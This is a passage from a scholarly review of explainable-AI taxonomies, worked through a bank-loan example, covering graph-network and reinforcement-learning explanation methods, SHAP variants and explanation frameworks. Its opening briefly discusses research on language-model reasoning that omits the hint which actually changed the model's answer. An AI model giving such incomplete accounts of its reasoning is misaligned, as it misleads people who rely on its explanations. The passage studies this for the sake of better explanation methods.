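where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. When the hint was the opinion of a Stanford professor, one model reached nearly 90% at k = 16, while the other two stayed below 50%. For hints in metadata or in a pattern of black squares, more samples made little difference. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that the failures with the professor's opinion are partly incompleteness.

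I don't think this measure helps their case much, because our applicant gets only one letter. If 2 out of 16 answers mention the hint, faithful@1 is 12.5% and faithful@8 is 77%, although no single answer has become more complete.

Their main distinction is still a good one, but whether it excuses an omission depends on what is being explained. "Add savings" leaves out the role of income, yet it explains well why the bank refused rather than approved. By the same standard, if a hint switched the model's answer from A to B, the hint explains why the model chose B rather than A, and a text that omits it omits the one thing the reader needed. Zaman and Srivastava show that a hint can act through reasoning that never mentions it. The text is then part of the cause, but someone who has only the text still can't learn from it that the hint changed the answer.

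Written reasoning is best classified as self-explanation, with two further entries for whether the answer depends on the text and how often the text mentions what changed the answer. Both entries require testing, and the results apply only to the model and kind of influence tested.

### What the older labels still tell a reader

The usual dimensions are still of some use for language models. Both surveys by Palikhe and colleagues record whether a method is local or global, though they replace "ante-hoc" and "post-hoc" with "prompt-time" and "post-hoc".

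The bank can use the stage label to see when it has to act. It can apply a post-hoc method to a letter it sent last month, if it has kept the model and the prompt. A prompt-time method, such as asking for reasoning, has to be in place before the model runs. It can also change the decision, since a model that reasons first may give a different answer. The later survey labels only four of its 24 methods prompt-time.

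Scope still separates explaining one letter from explaining how the model treats applicants in general, but the boundary has become harder to draw. The earlier survey labels ACDC, a method for finding circuits, as local, and the later one labels it global. Neither label fits well, because a circuit for one task covers more than one prompt but much less than the whole model. Sokol and Flach's middle value, "cohort", would fit better.

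Palikhe and colleagues' earlier survey marks whether each method needs access to the model's internals, which is close to the old question of applicability. This may be the most useful of the older labels, but the later survey drops it. Ten of the 24 methods don't need that access, and they are the only ones available to an outside auditor who can only send prompts to the bank's model. That auditor can't trace a refusal the way Lindsey and colleagues traced the answer "Austin".

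## Taxonomies made for graph networks and reinforcement learning

A language model's answer is hard to explain partly because it consists of many predictions. Graph neural networks and agents trained by reinforcement learning also differ from models that take in a table and output a label. A graph neural network takes in the connections between things as well as facts about each of them. A reinforcement learning agent makes a series of decisions, each of which changes the situation in which it makes the next. In 2018, Guidotti and colleagues noted the lack of explanation methods for networks and sequences, and researchers in both fields have since drawn up their own taxonomies.

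### Five accounts and four transfers

Suppose the bank uses a graph network to flag suspicious groups of accounts. Each account is a node, and an edge joins any two accounts that have exchanged money. Every account starts with a single feature, the number 1. In one round of message passing, each account adds up the values of its neighbours, which gives the number of accounts it deals with. The network takes the largest of these totals as the group's score and flags the group if the score is 3 or more.

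A group of five accounts, A to E, has the edges A–C, B–C, D–C and D–E. C has three neighbours, so the bank flags the group. The explanation consists of the edges A–C, B–C and D–C. Removing any one of them lowers the score to 2 and removes the flag, while removing D–E changes neither.

A ranking of node features can't show this because there is only one feature to rank. Scoring each account's copy of the feature separately does a little better. C's total is the sum of the values of A, B and D, so the gradient is 1 for those three accounts and 0 for C and E. But C, the account at the centre, then gets the same score as E, which had nothing to do with the flag, and the scores don't show who dealt with whom.

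No statement about the features alone could explain the flag. If we replace the edge B–C with A–B, all five features stay the same, but the accounts form a chain, no account has more than two neighbours, and the bank doesn't flag the group.

### Yuan and colleagues' taxonomy of graph explanations

In *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2020) separate instance-level methods, which explain the prediction for one input graph, from model-level methods, which describe the network's general behaviour. This is the usual split between local and global. They then divide instance-level methods by how they compute their scores, a criterion Speith calls functioning.

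| Branch | How it works | What some of its methods return |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients or features | uses gradients or hidden values as scores | Grad-CAM: nodes |
| Perturbation | hides parts of the graph and observes the prediction | GNNExplainer: edges and node features; SubgraphX: subgraphs |
| Decomposition | splits the output score backwards, layer by layer | LRP: nodes; GNN-LRP: walks |
| Surrogate | fits a simpler model to nearby data | GraphLIME: node features; PGM-Explainer: nodes |
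| Model-level | generates a graph that the network assigns to a class | XGNN: whole graph patterns |

A walk is a route that messages take from node to node over several rounds.

The four instance-level branches would suit an image classifier just as well. The new part is the right-hand column, where methods from the same branch can differ. GraphLIME would be useless for our flagged group because it scores only node features and explains only predictions about single nodes. PGM-Explainer could identify suspicious accounts but not the transfers between them. Yuan and colleagues use a comparison table, not the tree, to record what each method scores, so that table is the better starting point for a bank that needs to know which transfers mattered.

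Methods that come from image research can also cause problems when applied to graphs. GNNExplainer learns a "soft mask", a weight between 0 and 1 for each edge and feature, chosen to keep the prediction for the masked graph close to the original. In our example, a weight of 0.5 on D–C would give C a total of 2.5. But two accounts either have exchanged money or haven't, so the prediction would be for a graph that can't exist. Yuan and colleagues call this the "introduced evidence" problem. Methods that only keep or delete an edge avoid it, but they are harder to optimise because they can't adjust a mask gradually.

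Yuan and colleagues classify GNNExplainer as a method that treats the network as a black box. It doesn't seem to fit that category, because it adjusts its masks using gradients that pass through the network. An outside auditor who can only submit graphs and read the predictions couldn't run it.

Yuan and colleagues found only one model-level method, XGNN. It trains a generator that adds one edge at a time and gets a reward when the network assigns the growing graph to the chosen class. For the bank's flag, it might produce a star of one account linked to three partners. The pattern shows what the network responds to, but Yuan and colleagues warn that it may not occur in reality. XGNN therefore allows extra rules, such as a limit on how many bonds an atom can have.

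Yuan and colleagues also tested several methods by deleting the parts of each graph that a method marked as important and measuring how far the predicted probability fell. In one dataset, every node has the same features, and the label depends on whether the graph contains a five-node "house" or a five-node ring. With 30% of the graph marked, deleting the parts SubgraphX marked lowered the probability by 0.86, compared with 0.61 for Grad-CAM and 0.49 for parts chosen at random. They conclude that explanations that account for structure suit graph networks better.

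Their results on SST2, a set of sentences they had turned into graphs of words, complicate this. GNNExplainer scored 0.095, hardly better than random choice at 0.092, while DeepLIFT, which comes from image research, scored 0.245. Evidently, a method designed for graphs isn't necessarily good at explaining them. Node features probably explain more in that dataset because words, unlike our identical accounts, carry meaning of their own.

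### Counterfactual and self-explaining graph networks

Yuan and colleagues' tree has no branch for counterfactuals. *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) puts them in one taxonomy with "factual" methods, which look for the parts of a graph that support a prediction. For our flagged group, the factual explanation is all three of C's edges, while the smallest counterfactual is to remove any one of them, so there are three equally good counterfactuals. *From Text to Graph* (2025) describes two ways to find counterfactuals. One uses a neural network to alter the graph as little as possible, and the other searches the data for a similar graph with a different result.

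*Beyond Edge Deletion* (2026) considers counterfactuals that change both edges and node features, for instance to turn a molecule that a network classes as mutagenic into one it classes as non-mutagenic. The new molecule must also obey the rules of chemical bonding, because otherwise nobody could make it.

The field still lacked an agreed scheme in 2025, when Li, Wang and Yan complained in *Can Graph Neural Networks be Adequately Explained?* that there was no fine-grained taxonomy of these methods. Yuan and colleagues' main split is still in use, however. *NuGraph2 with Explainability* (2025) adopts it to describe earlier work, but borrows TCAV and probing to study what a network has computed after each round of message passing. The 2020 tree does not cover explanations of what a network represents internally, which Gilpin and colleagues treat as a separate category.

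*Towards Global Counterfactual-Based Self-Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2026) separates local from global counterfactuals, and post-hoc methods from networks that learn to produce explanations during training. It introduces a network that is both self-explaining and counterfactual. While learning to classify graphs, the network also learns reusable edits that change its predictions, such as one that turns several different images of a handwritten 0 into a 1.

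### An offer whose reason lies two months ahead

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes a state, chooses an action using a rule called its policy, receives a reward and moves to a new state. Many agents estimate each action's Q value, the total reward they can expect from taking that action now and following their policy afterwards.

Suppose such an agent handles the bank's refused applicants. It can turn an applicant away for good, which earns 0 points, or offer a savings account, which costs the bank 1 point. In the second month the applicant saves and the bank earns nothing. In the third month the bank can lend to an applicant who has saved, and earns 5 points in interest. Only people with a steady income manage to save, so the value of the offer is

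Q(offer) = −1 + 0 + 5I = 5I − 1

Our applicant has a steady income, so the offer is worth 4 points and the agent makes it. The Shapley values for this decision, measured against the all-zero reference, are 5 for income and 0 for both savings and default.

A second bank might never lend to these people and instead earn its 5 points in the second month, as commission for selling the new savers insurance. Its formula for Q(offer) is the same as the first bank's, so Shapley values, or any other method that looks only at how Q(offer) depends on the applicant's file, would give the same result. An applicant who asked either bank why they got the offer would learn that their income counted, but not whether the offer leads to a loan or a sales call.

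Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, recover the missing information by splitting the value by time step. If Oₕ is the expected outcome h steps after the action, then

Q(s, a) = O₀ + γO₁ + γ²O₂ + …

where γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. With no discount (γ = 1), the first bank's offer is −1, 0, 5 and the second bank's is −1, 5, 0. Both add up to 4, but only the first has its payoff in the month of the loan. The outcomes needn't be rewards. They can also be the probabilities of events, such as the chance that the bank lends in the third month.

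### Milani and colleagues' three categories

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) sorts 49 papers by the part of the agent they explain. Its feature importance category covers explanations of the immediate context of one action, such as the Shapley values for the savings offer. If we treat the state as the input and the action as the label, producing these explanations is the same task as explaining a classifier.

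Their second category covers the learning process and the agent's decision problem, meaning the states, actions, rewards and rules for how states change. Some of these methods find the training experiences that shaped the policy. Others split the reward by type, for example into the cost of the account and the interest on the loan. Splitting the reward would distinguish our two banks, since one earns interest and the other commission, but it wouldn't show when the money arrives.

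Policy-level explanations describe long-term behaviour. For the first bank, a summary might be "offers an account to anyone with a steady income, then lends to them two months later". Some methods build a summary from the states where the choice of action matters most, while others group similar states and show the moves between the groups.

Milani and colleagues' placement of decision-tree policies under feature importance is doubtful. They put them there because a tree shows which features led to each action, but the tree also covers every state the agent could meet, so it explains the whole policy.

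They also note that explanations in the second category generally can't be produced after training, because they need extra information or learning during it. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, prove a result of this kind. In their counterexample, two routes through a short chain of states both end in a reward of 2. The value at the start is 2 whichever route the agent expects to take, so the value doesn't show which route that is. Their solution is to have the agent also learn a record of the states it expects to visit.

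An agent's record of what it expects can differ from what would happen. Yau and colleagues trained a blackjack agent on a small, fixed set of past experience. Its record showed that it overestimated its chance of going bust, which explained why it stopped drawing cards too early. A simulation of its future games would show how it plays, but not this mistaken expectation.

Simulation is still useful for predicting what an action will lead to. In *SPOTting the Future*, Gozlan and Goldman (2026) describe SPOT, a method that samples an agent's likely actions, simulates their results and repeats this for several steps to build a tree of possible futures. They tested it on a simulated traffic light, with a stationary vehicle in one lane beyond the range of the sensors. The agent's input looked normal, so SHAP explained a decision that seemed reasonable. SPOT's tree showed that another signal phase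 would improve traffic, and SPOT advised the operator to intervene.

This illustrates well what an attribution to the current input leaves out, but it comes from a single scenario, and Gozlan and Goldman have yet to test the explanations on operators. SPOT presumably did well because its simulator contained the stationary vehicle. At a real junction, a simulator relying on the same sensors wouldn't include the vehicle.

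### Newer surveys of reinforcement learning

*A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) sorts methods into four levels: features, states, training data and the model. The main change from Milani and colleagues is the state level, which covers methods that find the critical steps in a series of actions. One of them, StateMask, trains a second network to replace the agent's actions with random ones wherever this hardly affects the final reward. The steps where it keeps the agent's actions are the critical ones. In the savings example, the second month would not be critical, because the agent has nothing to decide that month.

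Saulières (2025) reviews more than 250 papers in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* and sorts them by what their methods explain and how they explain it. The methods can explain the policy, a sequence of actions or a single action. This first criterion is close to Cabitza and colleagues' explanandum. Saulières includes stage and applicability in the second.

Saulières moves decision-tree policies to the policy level because he considers the readable policy the main result, from which the explanation of each action follows. He also divides explanations of single actions into feature importance and expected outcomes, so our applicant's Shapley values and the list −1, 0, 5 go in different categories. He counts 54 works on feature importance and about 30 on expected outcomes. Only 13 works in the review explain a sequence, although acting in sequences distinguishes these agents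 from classifiers.

### Which categories carry over

Applying both taxonomies to the original loan formula shows which of their categories depend on the type of model.

| Category | In the loan model |
|---|---|
| Gradients, perturbation, surrogates | apply to the formula |
| Decomposition | applies to the four-neuron version |
| Generating a typical input | gives the highest-scoring applicant: income, savings, no default |
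| Edges, walks and subgraphs | empty, because the file records no links |
| Feature importance | applies |
| Influential training experiences | applies if the bank fitted the formula to old loans |
| Rewards and expected outcomes | empty, because the formula stops at one decision |
| Policy-level summary | becomes an ordinary global explanation, such as the bank's tree |

Both taxonomies can also describe the loan model, because we can treat the loan file as a graph with one node and no edges, and the loan decision as a process with one step. Some categories stay empty, but this does no harm. Using a taxonomy made for the loan model on graph networks or reinforcement learning loses information, because it has no place to record that an explanation consists of three transfers or that a payoff comes in the third month.

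The general dimensions still apply, but some methods don't fit them well. Stage separates a tree policy, which is ante-hoc, from an explanation of a finished agent, which is post-hoc. Yau and colleagues' record of expected states is neither, because the agent remains opaque and the record has to be kept during training. Applicability has a similar problem. Gozlan and Goldman call SPOT model-agnostic because it works with any type of deep reinforcement learning, but it can't run without a simulator of the environment. Someone choosing a method needs to know what access it requires to both the model and the environment. Scope needs a middle value for sequences, which cover more than one action but much less than the whole policy.

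Functioning transfers most easily. SHAP's principle applies to the five accounts if we treat the edges as the players and the flag as the winnings. The flag appears only when all three of C's edges are present, so each of those edges gets 1/3 of the credit and the D–E edge gets 0.

Counterfactuals also transfer to reinforcement learning, but more things can change. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that an agent's behaviour can depend on its goals and on unexpected events as well as on input features. For the savings offer, one counterfactual that changes nothing in the applicant's file is "if the loan earned less than 1 point, the agent would turn you away".

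### New branches and new dimensions

Some of these gaps can be filled just by adding a category to an existing dimension. A taxonomy that lists what an explanation can consist of, such as input features, training examples and components, can also include edges, walks and subgraphs. The Shapley values for the edges support this, since they apply the same method to a different unit. Similarly, "sequence" can be added between local and global.

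The split between factual and counterfactual explanations works better as a dimension. Three independent labels can then describe the self-explaining graph network from 2026, whose explanations are counterfactual, global and built into the model.

A taxonomy also needs a dimension for time. Saulières's category of expected outcomes records that an explanation concerns the future, but it doesn't distinguish −1, 0, 5 from −1, 5, 0. Explanations in the other categories also involve different times. A heatmap can explain the agent's action in the first month or the third, a critical step has a position in the sequence, and an influential training experience happened before the agent met the applicant. A taxonomy should therefore record both which step an explanation is about and which steps its explanantia come from. For the loan formula both are always the present, which is probably why taxonomies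 made for classifiers don't have this dimension.

Research on graph networks would use it too. *From Explanations to Interventions* (2026) deals with counterfactuals for temporal graphs, in which the links change over time. If the bank's network used the timing of customers' transfers, an explanation of a flag would have to give the dates of the transfers as well as the accounts.

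## The same methods placed in every scheme

Five of the schemes are meant to cover explanation methods for any model: those of Guidotti and colleagues; Barredo Arrieta and colleagues; Speith; Schwalbe and Finzel; and Cabitza and colleagues. The table below places the same eight methods in each scheme. The last method is a traced circuit, such as the one that links "Dallas" to "Austin" in a language model.

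An asterisk marks a placement inferred from the scheme's definitions, not taken from its authors. An asterisk in a heading applies to the whole column, except that Speith himself puts counterfactuals and TCAV under feature relevance. A dagger (†) means that published classifications conflict or that the method doesn't fit the label well. "Agnostic" and "specific" are short for model-agnostic and model-specific. The last column gives the explanandum, explanantia and relation, in that order.

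| Method | Guidotti and colleagues | Barredo Arrieta and colleagues | Speith* | Schwalbe and Finzel | Cabitza and colleagues* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | transparent design or model explanation; decision tree | transparent or simplification | ante-hoc, global; or post-hoc, agnostic, global surrogate | transparent; or agnostic, global; tree | all decisions; tests on features; the tests imply each decision |
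| LIME | outcome explanation; feature importance | simplification and local explanation | post-hoc, agnostic, local; surrogate and feature relevance | agnostic, local; importance and contrastive | how the output varies near one input; features and sampled neighbours; linear fit |
| SHAP | outcome explanation; feature importance* | feature relevance | post-hoc, agnostic or specific, local; feature relevance | agnostic, local; importance and contrastive | gap from a reference; features and reference; average effect of adding each |
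| Integrated Gradients | inspection; sensitivity analysis† | feature relevance | post-hoc, specific, local; feature relevance | specific, local; importance | gap from a reference; features and reference; slopes added up along a path |
| Counterfactual | outcome explanation; no explanator*† | feature relevance† | post-hoc, agnostic, local; feature relevance† | agnostic, local; importance and contrastive | why this output and not another; changed features; the change switches the output |
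| TCAV | inspection; no clear explanator* | no type in the main tree* | post-hoc, specific, global; feature relevance | specific, global; importance or prototype† | scores for a class; a concept; sensitivity to it |
| Training-data attribution | outcome explanation; prototype selection* | agnostic; feature relevance† | post-hoc, agnostic or specific, local; examples | specific, global; importance and distribution† | one prediction; training examples; effect of leaving one out |
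| Traced circuit | outcome explanation or inspection; neuron activation* | no branch for transformers* | post-hoc, specific, local; surrogate | specific, local; graph* | one next word; internal components; causal steps |

The entries under Schwalbe and Finzel for counterfactuals and training-data attribution are their classifications of two specific methods, the Contrastive Explanations Method and influence functions, respectively.

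### Empty, double and disputed places

Counterfactuals, TCAV and the circuit are the only methods that have no place in some of the schemes. None of the three scores each input feature or returns a simple imitation of the whole model, and older taxonomists mostly built their categories around methods that do one or the other. SHAP fits easily into every scheme, even the one in the 2018 survey, which doesn't mention it.

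Decision trees appear in two places in every scheme that records stage, because a tree can either make the decisions itself or imitate another model that makes them. LIME also appears in two places, because it is a surrogate that produces feature scores, and Schwalbe and Finzel call it a "corner case" for that reason.

TCAV's double place comes from an inconsistency. Schwalbe and Finzel's text lists it among methods that return prototypes, and their table codes it as feature importance. Both labels make sense once TCAV is split into steps, as Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, do. They divide a network into a part h that turns the input x into internal activations and a part g that turns those activations into a prediction:

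f(x) = g(h(x))

The user supplies examples with and without a concept, such as images with and without dead tissue. TCAV learns a direction w and an offset β for which

w · h(x) + β

is positive when the concept is present and negative when it is absent. It then measures how the class score responds when the activations move in the direction w. The direction is a kind of prototype, a typical activation pattern for dead tissue, while the response is an importance score.

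Kůr and colleagues also separate methods like TCAV, where a user chooses the concept, from methods that discover concepts without labels. None of the five general schemes includes this distinction. It matters to a hospital because TCAV can't reveal that a network relies on a concept nobody thought to test.

Training-data attribution has a place in every scheme, but its labels conflict the most. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues list influence functions as model-agnostic, while Schwalbe and Finzel list them as model-specific. Schwalbe and Finzel's table also marks them as global, although influence functions can trace a single loan refusal to particular past borrowers. The schemes classify the type of explanation as feature relevance, feature importance combined with a distribution, or, in Schwalbe and Finzel's text, prototypes. Nauta and colleagues also choose prototypes, but their category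 includes concepts as well. A loan officer who searched their database for prototypes could therefore get a list of past borrowers or a learned concept.

The Dallas circuit is newer than these schemes but fits them better than that would suggest. Schwalbe and Finzel already include "graph" among their output types, which covers an attribution graph. The circuit is harder to place in Guidotti and colleagues' scheme. Its replacement model imitates the original network locally, which makes the problem outcome explanation. But the researchers then used the graph to describe the inside of the original network, which sounds more like inspection.

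### Translating labels into the triad

The four label-based schemes and the triad-based one record some of the same information. Scope describes the explanandum, so stating the explanandum also gives the scope. A scope label is less specific, because "local" covers both "why is the score 2 and not 0?" and "why did the bank refuse and not approve?"

Data modality only partly limits what a method can use to explain a model. A method for tables can point to columns, and a method for images can point to patches of pixels. But training examples and internal components can explain a model whatever kind of input it takes, and a TCAV concept needn't be part of the input.

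Stage and applicability describe how someone obtains an explanation, and the triad includes neither. Its only link to them is a partial one with applicability. A method whose explanans consists of internal model components cannot be model-agnostic, while one whose explanans consists of input features can be either model-agnostic or model-specific.

The relation isn't the same as stage, although a defender of the triad might say it can record stage. If the bank's tree makes the decisions, its tests produce them, while the tests in an auditor's copy only match them. That difference is worth recording, but post-hoc work can also aim to find the steps that produce an output, as when an engineer takes a neural network apart after training to look for them.

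Papers also use "stage" in different senses, which this translation doesn't account for. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* calls a method ex-post if it needs an actual case to explain, and ex-ante if it can describe the model without one. In that sense, stage is close to scope, so it does belong to the explanandum. A partial dependence plot is post-hoc in the usual sense because it is drawn after training, but it should count as ex-ante under this paper's definition because it doesn't need a particular case. Confusing the two senses would affect the paper's scoring, because a method counts towards an article of the EU's AI Act only if its stage and scope match the article's.

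### A test in both directions

Labels do not record everything in the triad of explanandum, explanantia and relation. The Shapley values, surrogate and counterfactual for the refused loan are all post-hoc, model-agnostic and local, but they have different explananda.

The triad doesn't record everything in the labels either. Two versions of SHAP show this, because they can give explanations with the same explanandum, explanantia and relation but different labels. Suppose the bank uses its three-question tree, and we want to explain why it approves a borrower with an income, savings and no default, when it would refuse the all-zero reference. An approval counts as 1 and a refusal as 0.

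The model-agnostic version runs the tree on mixtures of the two files. The bank approves a mixture only if it includes both the income and the savings, so each gets half the credit for the approval and the clean record gets none.

A tree-specific version computes the values from the tree's branches, using the same reference. The only branch that ends in approval tests three facts. The borrower differs from the reference on two of them, income and savings, so these two share the credit equally. The values are again 1/2, 1/2 and 0.

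In the triad, these are the same explanation, but producing them is very different in practice. An auditor who can only query the tree can't read its branches. The amount of computation also differs. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) point out in *Explaining by Removing* that TreeSHAP, the best-known version for trees, uses the branches to finish in polynomial time. So as facts are added, the work grows far more slowly than in an exact model-agnostic calculation. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) makes operational cost a separate axis alongside model specificity, which seems sensible because a bank may have full access to a model and still be unable to afford a method.

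The two versions agree only because they use the same reference, and in the software people use, the references often differ. Covert and colleagues explain that KernelSHAP, the usual model-agnostic version, fills in a missing feature with values drawn from the whole dataset. One common form of TreeSHAP instead follows both branches wherever the tree tests the missing feature, and weights each branch by how many cases in the data took it.

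Suppose nobody in the bank's data has a default, and three kinds of applicant are equally common: those with neither income nor savings, those with only an income, and those with both. The tree approves only the last kind, so the average approval rate is 1/3. Our refused applicant has an income but no savings. When only the income is known, KernelSHAP samples savings from all applicants, a third of whom have some, and gets an approval rate of 1/3. TreeSHAP uses only the branch for people with an income, half of whom have savings, and gets 1/2. The final values are as follows.

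| Version | Income | Savings | Past default |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0 | −4/12 | 0 |
| TreeSHAP, weighting branches by the data | 1/12 | −5/12 | 0 |

Both rows add up to −1/3, the difference between a refusal and the average, but only TreeSHAP counts the income in the applicant's favor. The results differ because the two versions use different stand-ins for missing features, which a careful entry in the triad would list under the explanantia. Someone who knew only that KernelSHAP is model-agnostic and TreeSHAP model-specific might wrongly attribute the difference to TreeSHAP's access to the inside of the model.

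### Three choices that determine a formula

Covert and colleagues, two of whom introduced SHAP in 2017, propose a scheme that records such differences exactly. It covers methods that measure a feature's influence by removing it from the model, and it specifies each method by three choices. They found 26 such methods, including SHAP, LIME, Breiman's shuffling test for random forests, and methods that blur parts of an image.

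The first choice is how to remove features. Let x be the input, S the set of features that remain and F(S) the model's output when only those are known. Three common ways to define F are

fixed stand-in values r: F(S) = f(x_S, r)

draws from the whole dataset: F(S) = average of f(x_S, X_rest)

draws from similar cases: F(S) = average of f(X) over cases where X_S = x_S

The third is the most faithful to how features occur together. Covert and colleagues prove that, of the ways of removing features, only this one keeps the resulting predictions consistent with the rules of probability. But it can give credit to a feature that the model never uses. Take the bank's original formula with all eight profiles equally common, and add the home-ownership record that the formula ignores, where people own a home exactly when they have savings. For our applicant's score of 2, against an average of 0.5,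 the Shapley values are:

| Removal | Income | Savings | Past default | Home ownership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draws from the whole dataset | 1.25 | −1.25 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Draws from similar cases | 1.17 | −0.58 | 1.5 | −0.58 |

When values are drawn from similar cases, knowing that the applicant owns no home is as informative as knowing that they have no savings, so the explanation attributes the score to both. Covert and colleagues think this helps detect hidden influences, such as a feature that stands in for a sensitive one, but can confuse someone who wants to know how the model calculates. A regulator looking for discrimination may well want the second row, but our applicant should get the first, because buying a home wouldn't change the score.

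The second choice is which behaviour to measure. Most of the methods measure a single prediction, while others measure the model's error on one case or over a whole dataset. Suppose two applicants have the same file as ours, but one would repay and the other would default. Their SHAP values are identical, but their LossSHAP values differ, because LossSHAP measures whether each feature makes a prediction more or less correct. The lack of savings gets a negative value for the applicant who would repay, because it pushes the bank towards a wrong refusal, and a positive value for the one who would default.

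This second choice also determines scope, since error over a dataset is a global behaviour and a single prediction is a local one. Unlike the usual "global" or "local" label, it also separates two local explanations that measure different things.

The third choice is how to summarise the results. With u(S) as the chosen behaviour when the features in S are known, one summary takes a single feature away from the full set:

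a = u(all features) − u(all except this one)

Another adds a single feature to the empty set:

a = u(this feature alone) − u(none)

Shapley values and LIME's linear model are further ways to summarise u, and some methods skip scores altogether and return a small set of features that matters most. For the borrower who scores 5, against the all-zero reference, three of these summaries give:

| Summary | Income | Savings | Sum |
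|---|---|---|---|
| Take one away | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Add one alone | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Shapley value | 3 | 2 | 5 |

When we remove one feature at a time, the bonus for having income and savings together is counted in full for each of them. When we add one feature alone, it is counted for neither. Only the Shapley values split the bonus between the two features and add up to the score. Most of the general schemes would label all three rows "feature importance".

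The choices are independent, so each combination defines a possible method. Covert and colleagues tried more than 60 new combinations. This is the strongest example so far of a taxonomy revealing gaps that researchers can fill, because each untried combination already has a formula that they can program straight away.

The two versions of LIME have separate entries because only the image version removes features by Covert and colleagues' definition, a difference that looser labels hide. LIME for images paints patches in a fixed colour, whatever was there before. LIME for tables replaces a category with a different one, so a yes-or-no feature always switches to the opposite answer. The result still depends on the original value, so the information isn't removed.

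The three choices do not fully determine a method's explanations. L2X and REAL-X, two methods that select the most informative features, make the same three choices but produce different explanations because REAL-X trains its helper model differently.

The framework also affects how people should read rankings of methods. Researchers often test an explanation by removing the features it marks as important and measuring how much worse the model performs, but they have to choose how to remove them. Covert and colleagues ran such tests on 100 images of handwritten digits. When they removed pixels with a helper model, Shapley explanations that used the same helper scored 3.151 on the deletion test, where higher is better, and those that used fixed stand-in values scored 0.466. When the test replaced pixels with zeros instead, the explanations that used fixed stand-in values scored higher. A bank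 that reads "method A beats method B" should check whether the test removes features the way method A does.

The framework's precision limits its coverage. Of the eight methods in the large table, only LIME and SHAP are among the 26. The framework excludes gradient-based methods such as Integrated Gradients, methods that pass scores backwards through a network, models that people can read directly, and counterfactuals that look for a small change to reverse a decision. Covert and colleagues defend excluding counterfactuals by arguing that a user would need many of them to see each feature's influence, while a removal method summarises many changes at once. That is true, but our applicant wants to know one thing to change. Covert and colleagues also cite a user study in which people were less likely to understand SHAP's charts than simpler explanations.

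On the loan formula with the all-zero reference, Integrated Gradients gives every applicant the same values as SHAP. But only one of the two methods is inside the framework, because the framework sorts methods by their procedure, not by the numbers they return.

### Recording each operation

The General Framework for Generating Explanations, which Jinfeng Zhong presents in *GFGE*, has much wider coverage. A user splits a method into operations, gives each operation one of five roles, and records how the operations depend on each other, rather than giving the whole method one label. The counterfactual for the refused loan uses four of the five roles.

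| Role | What belongs in it | The refused loan |
|---|---|---|
| Data interpretation | what the features mean and which of them can change | savings can change, a past default can't |
| Model interpretation | structure read directly from the model that makes the predictions | nothing, since the method only queries the formula |
| Output interpretation | outputs the model actually produced | 2 for the applicant; 0, 5 and −1 for the single changes |
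| Post-hoc analysis | extra work such as altering inputs, fitting a surrogate or searching | a search through the single changes |
| Aggregation | choosing and wording recorded claims for a reader | "You would have got the loan with savings" |

The rules for assigning roles are fairly strict. The approval the applicant wants is part of the question and doesn't belong to any role. Searching for a way to reach it is post-hoc analysis, and checking what the formula returns is output interpretation. Aggregation may select and rephrase claims but can't add new ones, so a language model that turns the results into a friendly letter can't add a reason that no earlier step supports.

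The framework also records each claim's source, the operation that produced it, the earlier claims it relies on, and its scope, assumptions and limits. These records are the framework's largest contribution. In the loan example, the claim that adding savings leads to approval comes from the formula and is certain. The claim that the applicant can add savings comes from someone's judgement, and it fails if the only way to save is to leave the job for a severance payment. If the applicant asked how to get a loan next year, the record would have to mark whether they can add savings as an unresolved gap. None of the label schemes would show this gap, because the counterfactual's labels are the same whether or not anyone has checked that the applicant can follow it.

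Zhong also treats the question, the audience and the context as inputs. The audience affects only aggregation, so a loan officer and an applicant who ask the same question in the same context get explanations that are worded differently but based on the same evidence. Zhong thus gives a specific role to the explainee, whom most of the general schemes leave out.

Decision trees fall into two categories, and classifying each operation separately explains why. Reading the tree that makes the decisions is model interpretation, while fitting a tree to another model's decisions is post-hoc analysis, even if the two trees look identical.

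To compare the framework with related ones, Zhong classifies three recent methods that each fall on a boundary between categories. Zhong places them in Schwalbe and Finzel's taxonomy, in a roadmap by Wang and colleagues that matches methods to stakeholders, and in the five roles.

CBM-zero maps a trained model's activations to concepts that people understand, so that someone can read how the concepts lead to the output. Under Schwalbe and Finzel's labels, it is concept-based and depends on access to the model. The five roles separate it into two steps, first building the mapping, which is post-hoc analysis, and then reading the converted model, which is model interpretation. The roles also show that someone still has to establish what the concepts mean.

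ReCalX addresses methods that alter the input and observe the model's probabilities. If those probabilities are unreliable on altered inputs, so is the explanation. The methods are labelled "perturbation-based" both before and after ReCalX's correction. In Zhong's scheme, an attribution presented without its assumption about reliability keeps a warning.

FaithLM has a language model write a rationale, intervenes to test whether the rationale reflects the model's behaviour, and revises it. The rationale counts as an output and the test as post-hoc analysis. The process involves no human readers, so it leaves open whether people understand the result.

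The comparison's design somewhat favours Zhong's framework. It compares what each scheme requires a user to write down, which is what the framework was built to improve. It also sums up Schwalbe and Finzel's treatment of each method in a phrase or two, without going through their 41 entries. Those entries include required inputs, interactivity and stability, which could hold part of the missing information. Zhong accepts that other frameworks might be extended to record the same things.

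Two of the eight methods are also hard to place. One is training-data attribution, which has no row in Zhong's table of ten families of methods. Its source would be the old loans used to train the bank's model, but the framework's only inputs are the trained model and the case to explain. A user could record the old loans under data interpretation, where Zhong puts the background data for SHAP, though the rule for that role doesn't mention training data.

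Zhong's table classifies finding a circuit's internal components as model interpretation and testing their importance as post-hoc analysis. But the Dallas circuit's components come from the replacement model, and the framework's own rule places fitted surrogates under post-hoc analysis. By that rule, most of the work on the circuit is post-hoc, including the steps that look most like reading the model. The rule seems right, and the table seems to count too much of this work as model interpretation.

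### Whether two people would agree

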